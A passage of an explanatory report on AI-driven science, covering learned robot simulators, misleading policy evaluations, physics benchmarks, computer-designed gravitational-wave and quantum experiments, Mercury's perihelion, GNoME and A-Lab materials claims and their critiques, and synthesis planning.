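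*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined similar updates with shorter predictions. Its learned simulator sometimes showed a robot grasping an object when the same actions would have failed in reality, and training on such scenes rewards the wrong behaviour. To give errors less time to build up, *WoVR* started some practice runs close to the difficult moment of a task. After a first round of training, it also updated the simulator with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy.

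Jiang and colleagues tested the result on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a conventional simulator, which here stands in for the world. A policy trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. Practice in the learned simulator raised this to 69.5%. Direct practice on LIBERO with the same total of 2,500 attempts reached only 44.6%, so an imperfect simulator can make limited data much more useful. An earlier method that relied on its learned simulator throughout reached 50.9%, but it brought no improvement on the longest tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. Jiang and colleagues' method raised success on those tasks from 13.8% to 35.8%. They also report gains on several real robots.

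Another approach is to estimate which imagined scenes are wrong. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives scenes a hallucination score and uses it to limit their effect on training. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict filter discards useful practice, while a loose one admits states the simulator cannot predict. It adds that even a familiar scene does not guarantee that the policy will do better in reality.

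### Whether a measured improvement is real

A test can be accurate on average and still approve the wrong changes. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple example. The true quality of 100 policies rises evenly from 0 to 1, and a test measures them all perfectly except that it swaps the values of two neighbours. Its average error is about 0.0002. But if a training process keeps proposing to replace the better of those two policies with the worse one, the test will approve the replacement every time.

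The researchers then examined 90 cases in two simple poker games and a collection of multiplayer games. In each case, a test that needed little computation chose among several proposed updates to a policy, and a more demanding evaluation measured how the updates would do after deployment, when the other players could respond. In 51 cases, none of the updates that the first test rated best was actually among the best. In one of the poker games, 2.5% of the apparent improvements made the policy worse when opponents made a single adjustment, and 51.7% did after eight adjustments. The first test had measured each update against opponents who did not adapt to it. The same problem arises when people respond to a policy.

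Evaluating every candidate intensively would avoid these mistakes, but resources seldom allow it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues concentrate evaluation on the candidates whose results are most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulator with eight candidate updates, this gave an average shortfall from the best available choice of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the same resources were spread evenly. The method also helped considerably in one of two poker games but made little difference in the other, and the main result for the multiplayer games was inconclusive. All the experiments took place in simulation, where the researchers could calculate what deployment would have shown.

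## Physics simulators built on known laws

The learned robot simulators often got the contact between a hand and a box wrong. Programs that simulate light or the motion of planets can be far more accurate, because they start from laws that physicists have tested for generations. How much this helps depends on the task. A simulator can be used to work out what a theory implies even if the theory doesn't match nature. To design an instrument, researchers need a simulator that includes everything that will affect it. To find that a law is wrong, they need information that a simulator built on that law cannot contain.

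### Calculating what a theory implies

Calculating a theory's consequences resembles mathematics, and AI systems have improved at it quickly. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models failed on most of its research-level problems. By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve 49 of the 50 problems that *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had collected from specialists.

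The specialists supplied unpublished problems from current research, with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many of them took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it enough to give a new answer. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they apply known techniques to a new case.

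For example, one problem is to find the Page time of a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. The Page time is roughly when the entropy of the radiation stops growing. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, but this one has four. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near the endpoints, where this is difficult. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The problem is set in a spacetime that curves differently from our universe, so no telescope could confirm the answer, which is correct if it follows from the equations.

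Astra could search the web and write programs, and it cost less than $3 per problem on average. It still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Each model attempted the set only once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

Astra's answers were checked against the experts' own, which are less reliable than a proof checker. Several were first marked wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right in each of these cases. Comparing final numbers also leaves the reasoning unchecked, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

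In the problem that Astra failed, the solver gets a curve and has to find a differential equation that would produce it, working backwards from data to a law. No other model solved it either. But this is only one problem, and its solution depends partly on a play on words in the question, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can find laws.

Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach calculations like these only after someone has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. They write that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler one that is just as interesting, though they did not measure this.

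### Searching for a better gravitational-wave detector

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as black hole collisions. LIGO, which first detected them in 2015, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters the returning light.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania that searches for better layouts for gravitational wave detectors. One laser, two light detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters can form about 3,000 layouts. Ten mirrors or beam splitters allow more than 100 million, each with its own continuous settings, such as distances and reflectivities.

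The researchers described all the layouts with a single grid rather than trying them one by one. Each cell contains a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A fully transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror, so adjusting how much light each mirror lets through can turn one layout into another. A grid of five by five cells has up to 463 adjustable numbers. Urania ran 1,000 searches in parallel, improving designs by small steps and removing parts that made no difference. Finesse, a program that simulates the optics, calculated how well each design would work. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

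At a frequency f, let N(f) be the noise in the detector's output and R(f) the strength of its response to a gravitational wave. Urania tried to make this as small as possible:

∫ log(N(f)/R(f)) df + penalties

The penalties ruled out light strong enough to distort the optics or overload the light detectors. The researchers also limited the parts to realistic values. For example, no light path could be longer than four kilometres.

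About 50 designs outperformed Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO. Voyager's own settings were first optimised for each range of frequencies, so the advantage had to come from a better layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers in general | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
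| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The average sensitivity gain for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was a factor of 4.1. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space and could observe about 69 times as many events.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari's team needed months to understand how one of the designs worked. It sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. This probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari said he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had proposed it.

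### What the detector simulator leaves out

Urania also found loopholes. When the researchers calculated the noise at too few frequencies, the program produced designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. These designs scored well but would work badly at the frequencies in between. Using 100 frequencies solved the problem.

A more serious gap was thermal noise, the tiny movements that heat causes in mirror coatings, which the main comparison with Voyager leaves out. Some of the best designs bounced light between 10-gram mirrors placed close together, and the researchers calculated that their thermal noise was "unacceptably high". They raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Over a longer distance the beam can be wider, which averages out more of the movement. Even then, the general-purpose design needs better mirror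 coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

*Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group at Caltech, lists other effects that the model still omits, including heat in the mirrors' suspensions, small changes in local gravity, misaligned mirrors, and instabilities caused by the light and mirrors acting on each other. Accounting for these effects could change which layout is best. To simulate manufacturing errors, Krenn and colleagues altered every setting of three designs at random by up to about 0.1% and then readjusted the lasers and other tunable parts. The designs lost some sensitivity, but the researchers did not consider the loss unreasonable.

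None of these problems casts doubt on the laws of optics. Physicists know the omitted effects and can add them to the simulator, but this takes more programming and slows the calculations. Until they do, the large gains in the table are predictions about a simplified detector. Adhikari's estimate for LIGO itself is much smaller. He told Quanta Magazine that the detector would have been 10–15% more sensitive if these ideas had been available when it was built.

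Nobody has yet tested the designs in a full detector. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a 2025 news report, describes a few as possible upgrades to existing observatories if tests succeed. Building LIGO and bringing it to its first detection took more than 20 years, so a full test of a new layout could be slow and expensive.

Later work has made the search faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains a neural network to imitate Finesse, uses it to find promising designs, and then checks them with Finesse. This catches errors in the network but not errors in Finesse. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) still scores detectors on simulated quantum noise and two kinds of laser noise, with no term for heat. Engineers also train controllers in simulation and then run them on real machines, including LIGO's feedback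 systems.

### Quantum experiments that laboratories have built

Urania grew out of software for designing experiments with single photons (particles of light). These experiments fit on a table, so physicists have been able to build some of the designs and measure how well they work.

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) introduced Melvin, the first of these programs. Melvin arranges components such as mirrors, beam splitters and holograms at random, calculates the resulting quantum state by algebra, and reports any arrangement that meets the user's criteria. In one search, with about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, it ran for 150 hours on a laptop and found 51 experiments that each produce a different kind of entanglement (where particles share a single quantum state).

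One of them produces three photons in the state

(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩)/√3

Each of the three photons gives 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability when measured, and all three always give the same value. Physicists had tried and failed to design such an experiment by extending simpler ones. Erhard, Malik and colleagues built Melvin's design and reported the results in *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017). The state they produced had a fidelity of 75.2%, where 100% would be a perfect match. This showed that the design worked, because any fidelity above 66.7% rules out simpler kinds of entanglement.

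The laboratory result fell short of 100% because real components are imperfect. At one beam splitter, for example, an unwanted outcome would cancel completely if the photons were indistinguishable, but the experiment suppressed it by only 83.4%. The experiment also produced only 1,652 useful events in 378 hours. Melvin's algebra correctly predicted which state the experiment would produce, but it could not predict the state's quality because it assumed ideal components.

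A later program, PyTheus, found a new way to entangle photons that have never met. The usual method starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each. PyTheus's design has four sources, each of which occasionally emits an ordinary, unentangled pair. The physicists keep only the cases in which one photon arrives on each of four paths. This can happen in two ways:

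- Sources 1 and 2 fire, and the photons on the two outer paths are both vertically polarised (V).
- Sources 3 and 4 fire, and the photons on the outer paths are both horizontally polarised (H).

The paths overlap so closely that nothing in the apparatus records which sources fired. The two possibilities therefore combine, and the outer photons end up in the entangled state (|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2, even though they came from different sources.

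Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was at first convinced the design was wrong. His team then confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis. Wang, Hou and colleagues built it in Nanjing (*Entangling independent particles by path identity*, 2024) and measured a fidelity of 86.8%. In a Bell test, which cannot give a score above 2 without entanglement, they scored 2.27 ± 0.08.

Physicists also learned a general technique from these programs. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) describes how they studied Melvin's output and noticed that overlapping the paths of photons could create entanglement in many other experiments. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) lists a hundred new designs. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends the Nanjing idea to more complex states.

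Researchers can also use simulators to design much larger machines. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) gives the example of Wendelstein 7-X, an experimental fusion reactor in Germany. It confines plasma with 50 computer-designed magnetic coils, each about 3.5 metres across, and first produced plasma in 2015.

### Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds

All these designs assume that the simulator's laws are right. Training in a simulator cannot reveal that one of its laws is wrong, as the example of Mercury's orbit shows.

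Mercury moves around the Sun in an ellipse, and the ellipse slowly turns. Seen from Earth, it turns by 5,599 arcseconds per century, according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. About 5,026 arcseconds come from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the direction astronomers measure from. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530. Newton's theory does not explain the remaining 43 arcseconds.

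Suppose an agent trains in a simulated solar system that obeys Newton's laws exactly. It can move planets, restart orbits and watch for a million years. It will measure Mercury's orbit turning by 530 arcseconds per century because of the other planets, calculate the same figure from Newton's laws, and find nothing left to explain. The real orbit turns by another 43 arcseconds per century, but this error in the simulator shows up only when someone compares the simulator with the sky. Even if the agent proposed general relativity, its predictions for the simulated Mercury would be wrong by those 43 arcseconds, so an agent rewarded for accurate predictions would learn to prefer Newton's laws.

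Real observations reveal the discrepancy but do not explain it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to predict an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of his predicted position. In 1859 he found that Mercury's orbit turned too fast, by an estimated 38 arcseconds per century. Simon Newcomb's improved 1882 figure was 42.95, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, which compares several such crises in science, explains that a ring of dust near the Sun could not account for the motion either, because it would have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways astronomers did not observe.

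Another possibility was to change Newton's law. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians each time the planet goes round. Asaph Hall showed that δ = 0.00000016 would be enough for Mercury, which makes about 415 orbits per century:

π × 0.00000016 × 415 ≈ 0.00021 radians ≈ 43 arcseconds

But the same law would turn the Moon's orbit by almost 140 extra arcseconds per century, since the Moon goes round far more often. Observations of the Moon ruled this out.

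General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, predicts an extra turn per orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 42.98 per century. Hall had chosen his exponent to fit Mercury, whereas Einstein's formula has no adjustable parameters.

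An agent with access to astronomical records could have found the discrepancy as Le Verrier did, but it would also have had to take it seriously. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ding and Li that tested language models on simulated discovery tasks. The models could extend known results, but they consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they may no longer have this weakness.

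### Could an agent reason its way to relativity?

*Testing gravity with the two-body problem* (2020) notes that Einstein wanted a theory of gravity that would incorporate both special relativity and Newton's laws. He did not set out to explain Mercury's orbit. In Newton's theory, if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change immediately, but special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. An agent could notice this conflict without a telescope and look for a theory that removes it. AI systems that can prove famous conjectures might be good at this kind of work.

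This is a good reply only if the agent already knows special relativity. A simulator with only Newtonian mechanics and gravity has no speed limit, so there is no conflict to notice. Physicists arrived at special relativity by studying electricity, magnetism and light, and the agent would need their measurements or texts that report them. Today's language models were trained on such texts, but also on texts about general relativity, so if they derived it now, that would not show that they could have discovered it.

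Consistency also leaves more than one candidate. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity. It is a coherent theory, but it makes different predictions:

| | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit, arcseconds per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge, arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0 or 0.87, depending on whether gravity acts on light |
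| Nordström | −7 | 0 |
| General relativity | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | 43 | About 1.75 |

So an agent that had reasoned its way to both theories would still need an observation to choose between them. Mercury's orbit would be enough, even without a very precise measurement, since Le Verrier's figure of 38 is much closer to 43 than to −7. Astronomers had published that figure decades before either theory existed, so an agent with access to their records could have made the comparison at once. Measuring the bending of starlight required a new observation, which British astronomers made during a solar eclipse in 1919.

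## Predicted materials and what laboratories found

Chemists have had a very accurate equation for the behaviour of electrons since 1926, but solving it exactly takes too much computation for almost any substance of practical interest. Programs that search for new materials therefore use an approximation to the equation, and the fastest ones use a neural network trained to reproduce the approximation's results. These programs have predicted hundreds of thousands of crystals. Laboratories have made only a small fraction of them, and chemists dispute whether some of those were new.

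### Why chemists approximate a known equation

The solution to Schrödinger's equation, called the wavefunction, depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so a table of its wavefunction with ten points per coordinate would contain 10³⁰ numbers. Chemists have much better methods than a table, but the computation needed for an exact solution still rises steeply with each added electron.

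Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by working with the electron density n(r), the average number of electrons around each point r. The density has only three coordinates however many electrons there are, so the same table would need just 1,000 numbers. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density is enough to determine the lowest possible energy. In practice, chemists divide the electrons' energy into four parts:

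E[n] = T[n] + ∫ v(r)n(r) dr + J[n] + E_xc[n]

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not repel one another, the integral is their attraction to the nuclei, and J is their average repulsion. E_xc covers everything else. Nobody knows a usable exact formula for it, so each version of DFT approximates it differently. A version called PBE is fast enough for large searches, while r²SCAN is usually more accurate but several times slower.

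Even DFT is expensive. Its cost grows with the cube of the system's size, as *Formula Graph Self‐Attention Network for Representation‐Domain Independent Materials Discovery* notes, so doubling the number of atoms takes about eight times as much computation. A neural network trained on DFT results can estimate an energy far more quickly, but this adds a second error:

network − reality = (network − DFT) + (DFT − reality)

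Training on more DFT calculations can shrink the first error but not the second.

Small errors in energy can cause large errors in predicted reaction rates. Molecules must get over an energy barrier B to react, and the reaction rate is roughly proportional to e^(−B/RT), where T is the temperature and R is a constant. At room temperature, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). If a program overestimates the barrier by 1.4 kcal/mol, its predicted rate is too low by a factor of e^(1.4/0.59), or about ten. An error of 2.8 kcal/mol makes the rate wrong by a factor of about a hundred. At 1,000 °C, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol would change the rate by a factor of only 1.7.

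### What "stable" means in the calculation

A program predicts whether a crystal is stable by comparing its energy with the energies of other substances the same atoms could form. Suppose the pure elements A and B each have an energy of 0, and a known compound AB has an energy of −100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. (An error of 1.4 kcal/mol is about 61 meV.) If someone proposes a new compound, A₃B, the same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and pure A. Half of the atoms would be in AB, so the mixture would have an energy of −50 meV per atom.

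If A₃B has an energy of −60, it is stable, because breaking up into the mixture would require energy. If it has an energy of −40, it is unstable, even though its energy is lower than that of the pure elements. The lowest energies that any combination of known substances can reach form a boundary called the convex hull. Stable compounds lie on the hull, and the farther a compound is above it, the less stable it is.

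The result therefore depends on the competitors as well as the candidate. If the real energy of AB is −130, the mixture's energy is −65, and A₃B at −60 is not stable. Finding a better competitor can have the same effect. The comparison also usually assumes absolute zero, and it doesn't show how to make the compound.

### How GNoME found its candidates

DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) searched for stable crystals on a very large scale. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe a loop with four steps:

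1. A program takes known crystals and replaces all or some of the atoms of one element with another. This produced more than a billion candidates in total.
2. Ten neural networks estimate each candidate's energy, and the program keeps those that look stable or nearly stable.
3. DFT calculates the energies of the most promising candidates, letting the atoms settle into their best positions.
4. The results become training data for the networks, and the stable crystals become starting points for more substitutions.

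A second method started from chemical formulas alone. For each formula that a network rated as promising, the program tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms and used DFT to find the best.

After six rounds, the networks' average error had fallen from 21 to 11 meV per atom. DFT initially confirmed fewer than 6% of the crystals selected by the first method, but by the end it confirmed more than 80%. For formulas alone, the rate rose from under 3% to 33%. These rates show how well the networks reproduced DFT's results. The loop resembles AlphaZero's, but it relies on DFT, which is an approximation, where AlphaZero uses the actual rules of the game.

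GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the substances in earlier databases. Many were unstable relative to other structures GNoME had found, which left 381,000 on the final hull. About 48,000 stable crystals were known before, and GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 entries that earlier databases had listed as stable. Later discoveries could displace GNoME's crystals in the same way.

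A search that keeps the candidates with the lowest energies also favours those whose energies DFT underestimates. To test for this, Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of their PBE results with r²SCAN, another version of DFT. Of the crystals with two or three elements, 84% remained stable, compared with 90% for the Materials Project, an existing database. So most of the predictions did not depend on PBE's particular errors, but the test could not reveal errors from simplifications that both versions share.

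While GNoME's search was under way, chemists who were not following its predictions made 736 of the 381,000 crystals on its list. This shows that the method can find real compounds. The 736 are 0.2% of the list, but that is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the others chemists had tried to make.

### Are the predicted crystals new and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined part of GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Their most important objection concerns crystals that contain two very similar elements. For example, GNoME predicts a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions in a regular pattern. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and almost the same size,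 so in a real crystal they would almost certainly be mixed at random.

This follows from how temperature affects stability. At temperature T, the arrangement with the lowest free energy wins:

F = E − TS

S is the entropy, which is higher for a random arrangement. If two kinds of ion share a set of positions equally and at random, the TS term is worth about 76 meV per position at 1,000 °C. A regular pattern is more stable at that temperature only if it lowers the energy by more than that, and swapping two nearly identical ions changes the energy very little. At absolute zero, TS is zero, so the regular pattern is more stable if its energy is lower by any amount. GNoME's calculations can therefore predict an ordered crystal where a chemist would get a disordered one, often of a type already in the literature.

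Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of this artificial ordering throughout the list. Such ordering makes a crystal less symmetric. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's predictions cover about a third of them, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which holds mostly experimental structures, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of entries. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten predictions at random and found a known counterpart for each structure, usually with higher symmetry.

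Other predictions are impractical. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce. A tonne of uranium in ore yields less than a milligram of actinium's longest-lived isotope. Another 23,529 predictions contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups together make up about 11% of the list.

According to 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*, DeepMind replied, "We stand by all claims", and pointed out that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Those syntheses are evidence that the method finds real materials, which Cheetham and Seshadri had not disputed. They considered the approach sound and expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, although they had not found any.

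Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new types of structure in the list, whereas Cheetham and Seshadri expect few. Part of the gap probably arises because arranging two similar metals in a new pattern can lead a program to classify a familiar crystal as a new type. A sample of ten is too small to estimate how many of the 381,000 have this problem, but the symmetry statistics cover the whole list and suggest that it is common.

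### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, was designed to make predicted compounds without human help. Its robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, an algorithm proposes another recipe. In November 2023, the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked their stability against DeepMind's data.

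The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify the crystal, a chemist or program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. But different structures can give almost the same pattern, so a good fit does not prove that the structure is right.

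In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found at least one serious error in 35 of the 36 compounds the team had classified as full successes. In the most common error, which Cheetham and Seshadri also found in GNoME, the calculation had predicted an ordered version of a crystal that chemists already knew in disordered form. The X-ray data gave no evidence that the A-Lab's samples were ordered.

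Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in a regular pattern, which should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measurement shows no such peak. Ordinary magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix freely, and the spacing of the mixture's atoms changes in proportion to its composition. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should have

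0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203 ångströms.

The value for the A-Lab's structure is 4.203. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the robots had made this familiar mixture. Five other products were probably lead compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

The A-Lab's software was poorly equipped to detect such problems. The supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning agent that adjusted the proposed structures to fit the measurements. The agent was rewarded for improving the fit in few steps and had trained on eight X-ray patterns of a single compound. The team handled another simulator error more successfully. DFT predicted crystals that were 4.3% too large on average, which shifts the X-ray peaks, and neural networks trained on experimental structures reduced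 the error to about 1.8%.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, replied to early criticism in December 2023 with more data and argued that it confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four as inconclusive, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

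In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues withdraw the claim of 41 discoveries but don't accept all of the criticism. They report that they could fit each of the 36 successful patterns well only by including the target compound. They also count a synthesis as successful if it produces a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, the A-Lab can succeed by making a known compound, so both sides can be right about many of the samples. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of automated laboratories, still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

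### Which step failed

Prediction, synthesis and identification each failed for some of the targets:

| Step | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The calculation predicted an order that the data did not show | 24 of the 36 successes that Leeman and colleagues checked |
| Prediction | DFT probably gave the wrong energy | 3 of 17 failed targets |
| Synthesis | The powders reacted too slowly, evaporated or formed a glass | 13 of 17 failed targets |
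| Identification | The proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly | 18 of the 36 successes that Leeman and colleagues checked |
| Identification | The data fitted the target and known compounds equally well | 4 of all 57 targets |
| Novelty check | The ICSD already listed the compound | 3 of the 36 successes that Leeman and colleagues checked |

Unlike the 36 successes in the corrected paper, the 36 that Leeman and colleagues checked include two that needed human help and leave out several partial successes. A single compound could have several errors. The calculation had already predicted that the remaining failed target would be slightly unstable.

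One prediction failed because the calculated energy of a competing compound was wrong. The A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ but kept getting LaMnO₃. DFT puts LaMnO₃ at 120 meV per atom above the hull, which would make it very unstable, yet chemists make it routinely. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, the target would no longer be predicted to be stable, so no change to the recipe could fix the problem.

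Slow reactions were the most common obstacle, affecting 11 of the 17 failed targets. The team sometimes overcame this with standard methods, making two more of the targets by heating some samples to a higher temperature or grinding them again and reheating them.

The computed stability of a target did not clearly predict whether the A-Lab could make it. This is weaker evidence against DFT than it may seem, because every target was on the hull or within 10 meV of it. The experiment couldn't show how well DFT separates such compounds from very unstable ones.

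### Materials that laboratories have confirmed since

Chemists have made more of the predicted materials since 2023, but the number is still small. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, reports that AI has identified millions of structures as stable, of which laboratories had made several hundred. Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine, writes that most AI-generated crystals either will never form or have no useful properties.

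In one encouraging case, described in a presentation by DeepMind's Aykol (2024), chemists used GNoME's predicted stabilities to decide which experiments to try and made new chlorides containing four elements. They still needed the experiments to find out which compounds could be made.

In January 2025, Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties. They asked it for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169. The property prediction was useful, but the tantalum and chromium in the sample were disordered. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that the disordered compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

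Predictions of useful properties can also be wrong. Work involving Meta proposed more than 100 materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air, and Nature reports that these drew criticism similar to that of GNoME.

The July 2026 *Scientific American* article *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab is about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still choose the direction of its research, and the article concludes that they also have to verify and interpret the results.

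### Planning a synthesis as a game

Finding a way to make a molecule is the part of chemistry that most resembles Go. Chemists often plan backwards from the molecule they want. For aspirin, for example, a rule for breaking a certain type of bond gives salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A laboratory can buy both, so the plan is complete. If it couldn't buy salicylic acid, another rule would lead back to phenol and carbon dioxide.

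In this game, a position is the set of molecules that the chemist still has to make. A move applies a reaction rule to one of them and replaces it with simpler ones. The player wins when every remaining molecule is for sale. A complicated molecule may allow many moves at every stage, and a promising first move may lead to something that nobody can make.

Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller applied AlphaGo's type of search to this game in *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI* (2018). Their program extracted its rules from about 12 million published reactions. One neural network selected promising rules, a second filtered out reactions that seemed unlikely to work, and a third helped quickly estimate whether a position could lead to a win. The program found routes for almost twice as many molecules as a traditional search and was 30 times as fast. In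 a blind comparison, 45 chemists rated its routes and published ones about equally on average.

Unlike a winning line in Go, a winning sequence here is a proposal that may fail in the laboratory. A reaction rule describes the atoms near the bond that changes, but another part of the molecule may react first or interfere. The rule also may not specify the temperature, the solvent or how much product to expect. Losses compound over a long route. If each of ten successive steps converts 80% of the material, only about 11% is left, and if each converts 50%, only about 0.1% is left. The chemists' ratings showed that the routes looked plausible, which is weaker evidence than carrying them out.

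Chemists also seldom publish failed reactions, so Segler and his co-authors had to invent negative examples. They applied their rules to known starting materials and assumed that any product missing from the literature doesn't form. That assumption is often reasonable, but some of those reactions might work.

Later work suggests that expert knowledge can fill some of these gaps. Chematica, developed by Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues, combines search with a large collection of rules written by chemists, including rules for planning several steps ahead. In 2020, its developers reported that laboratories had carried out three of its routes to complex natural products. In *Artificial Intelligence for Retrosynthetic Planning Needs Both Data and Expert Knowledge* (2024), Felix Strieth-Kalthoff, Grzybowski and colleagues argued that planners trained only on examples of reactions had stopped improving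 and were behind hybrid systems like Chematica. They attributed this to both a shortage of published data and biases in it. Grzybowski has an interest in that conclusion, and the comparison may have changed because AI models have improved a great deal since 2024.

Making inorganic powders is harder to plan because chemists know fewer reliable rules for how solids react. The A-Lab based its first recipes on 33,343 published procedures, choosing ingredients that had worked for similar compounds. This was enough to make 30 of the 36 compounds in the corrected paper, but only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target.

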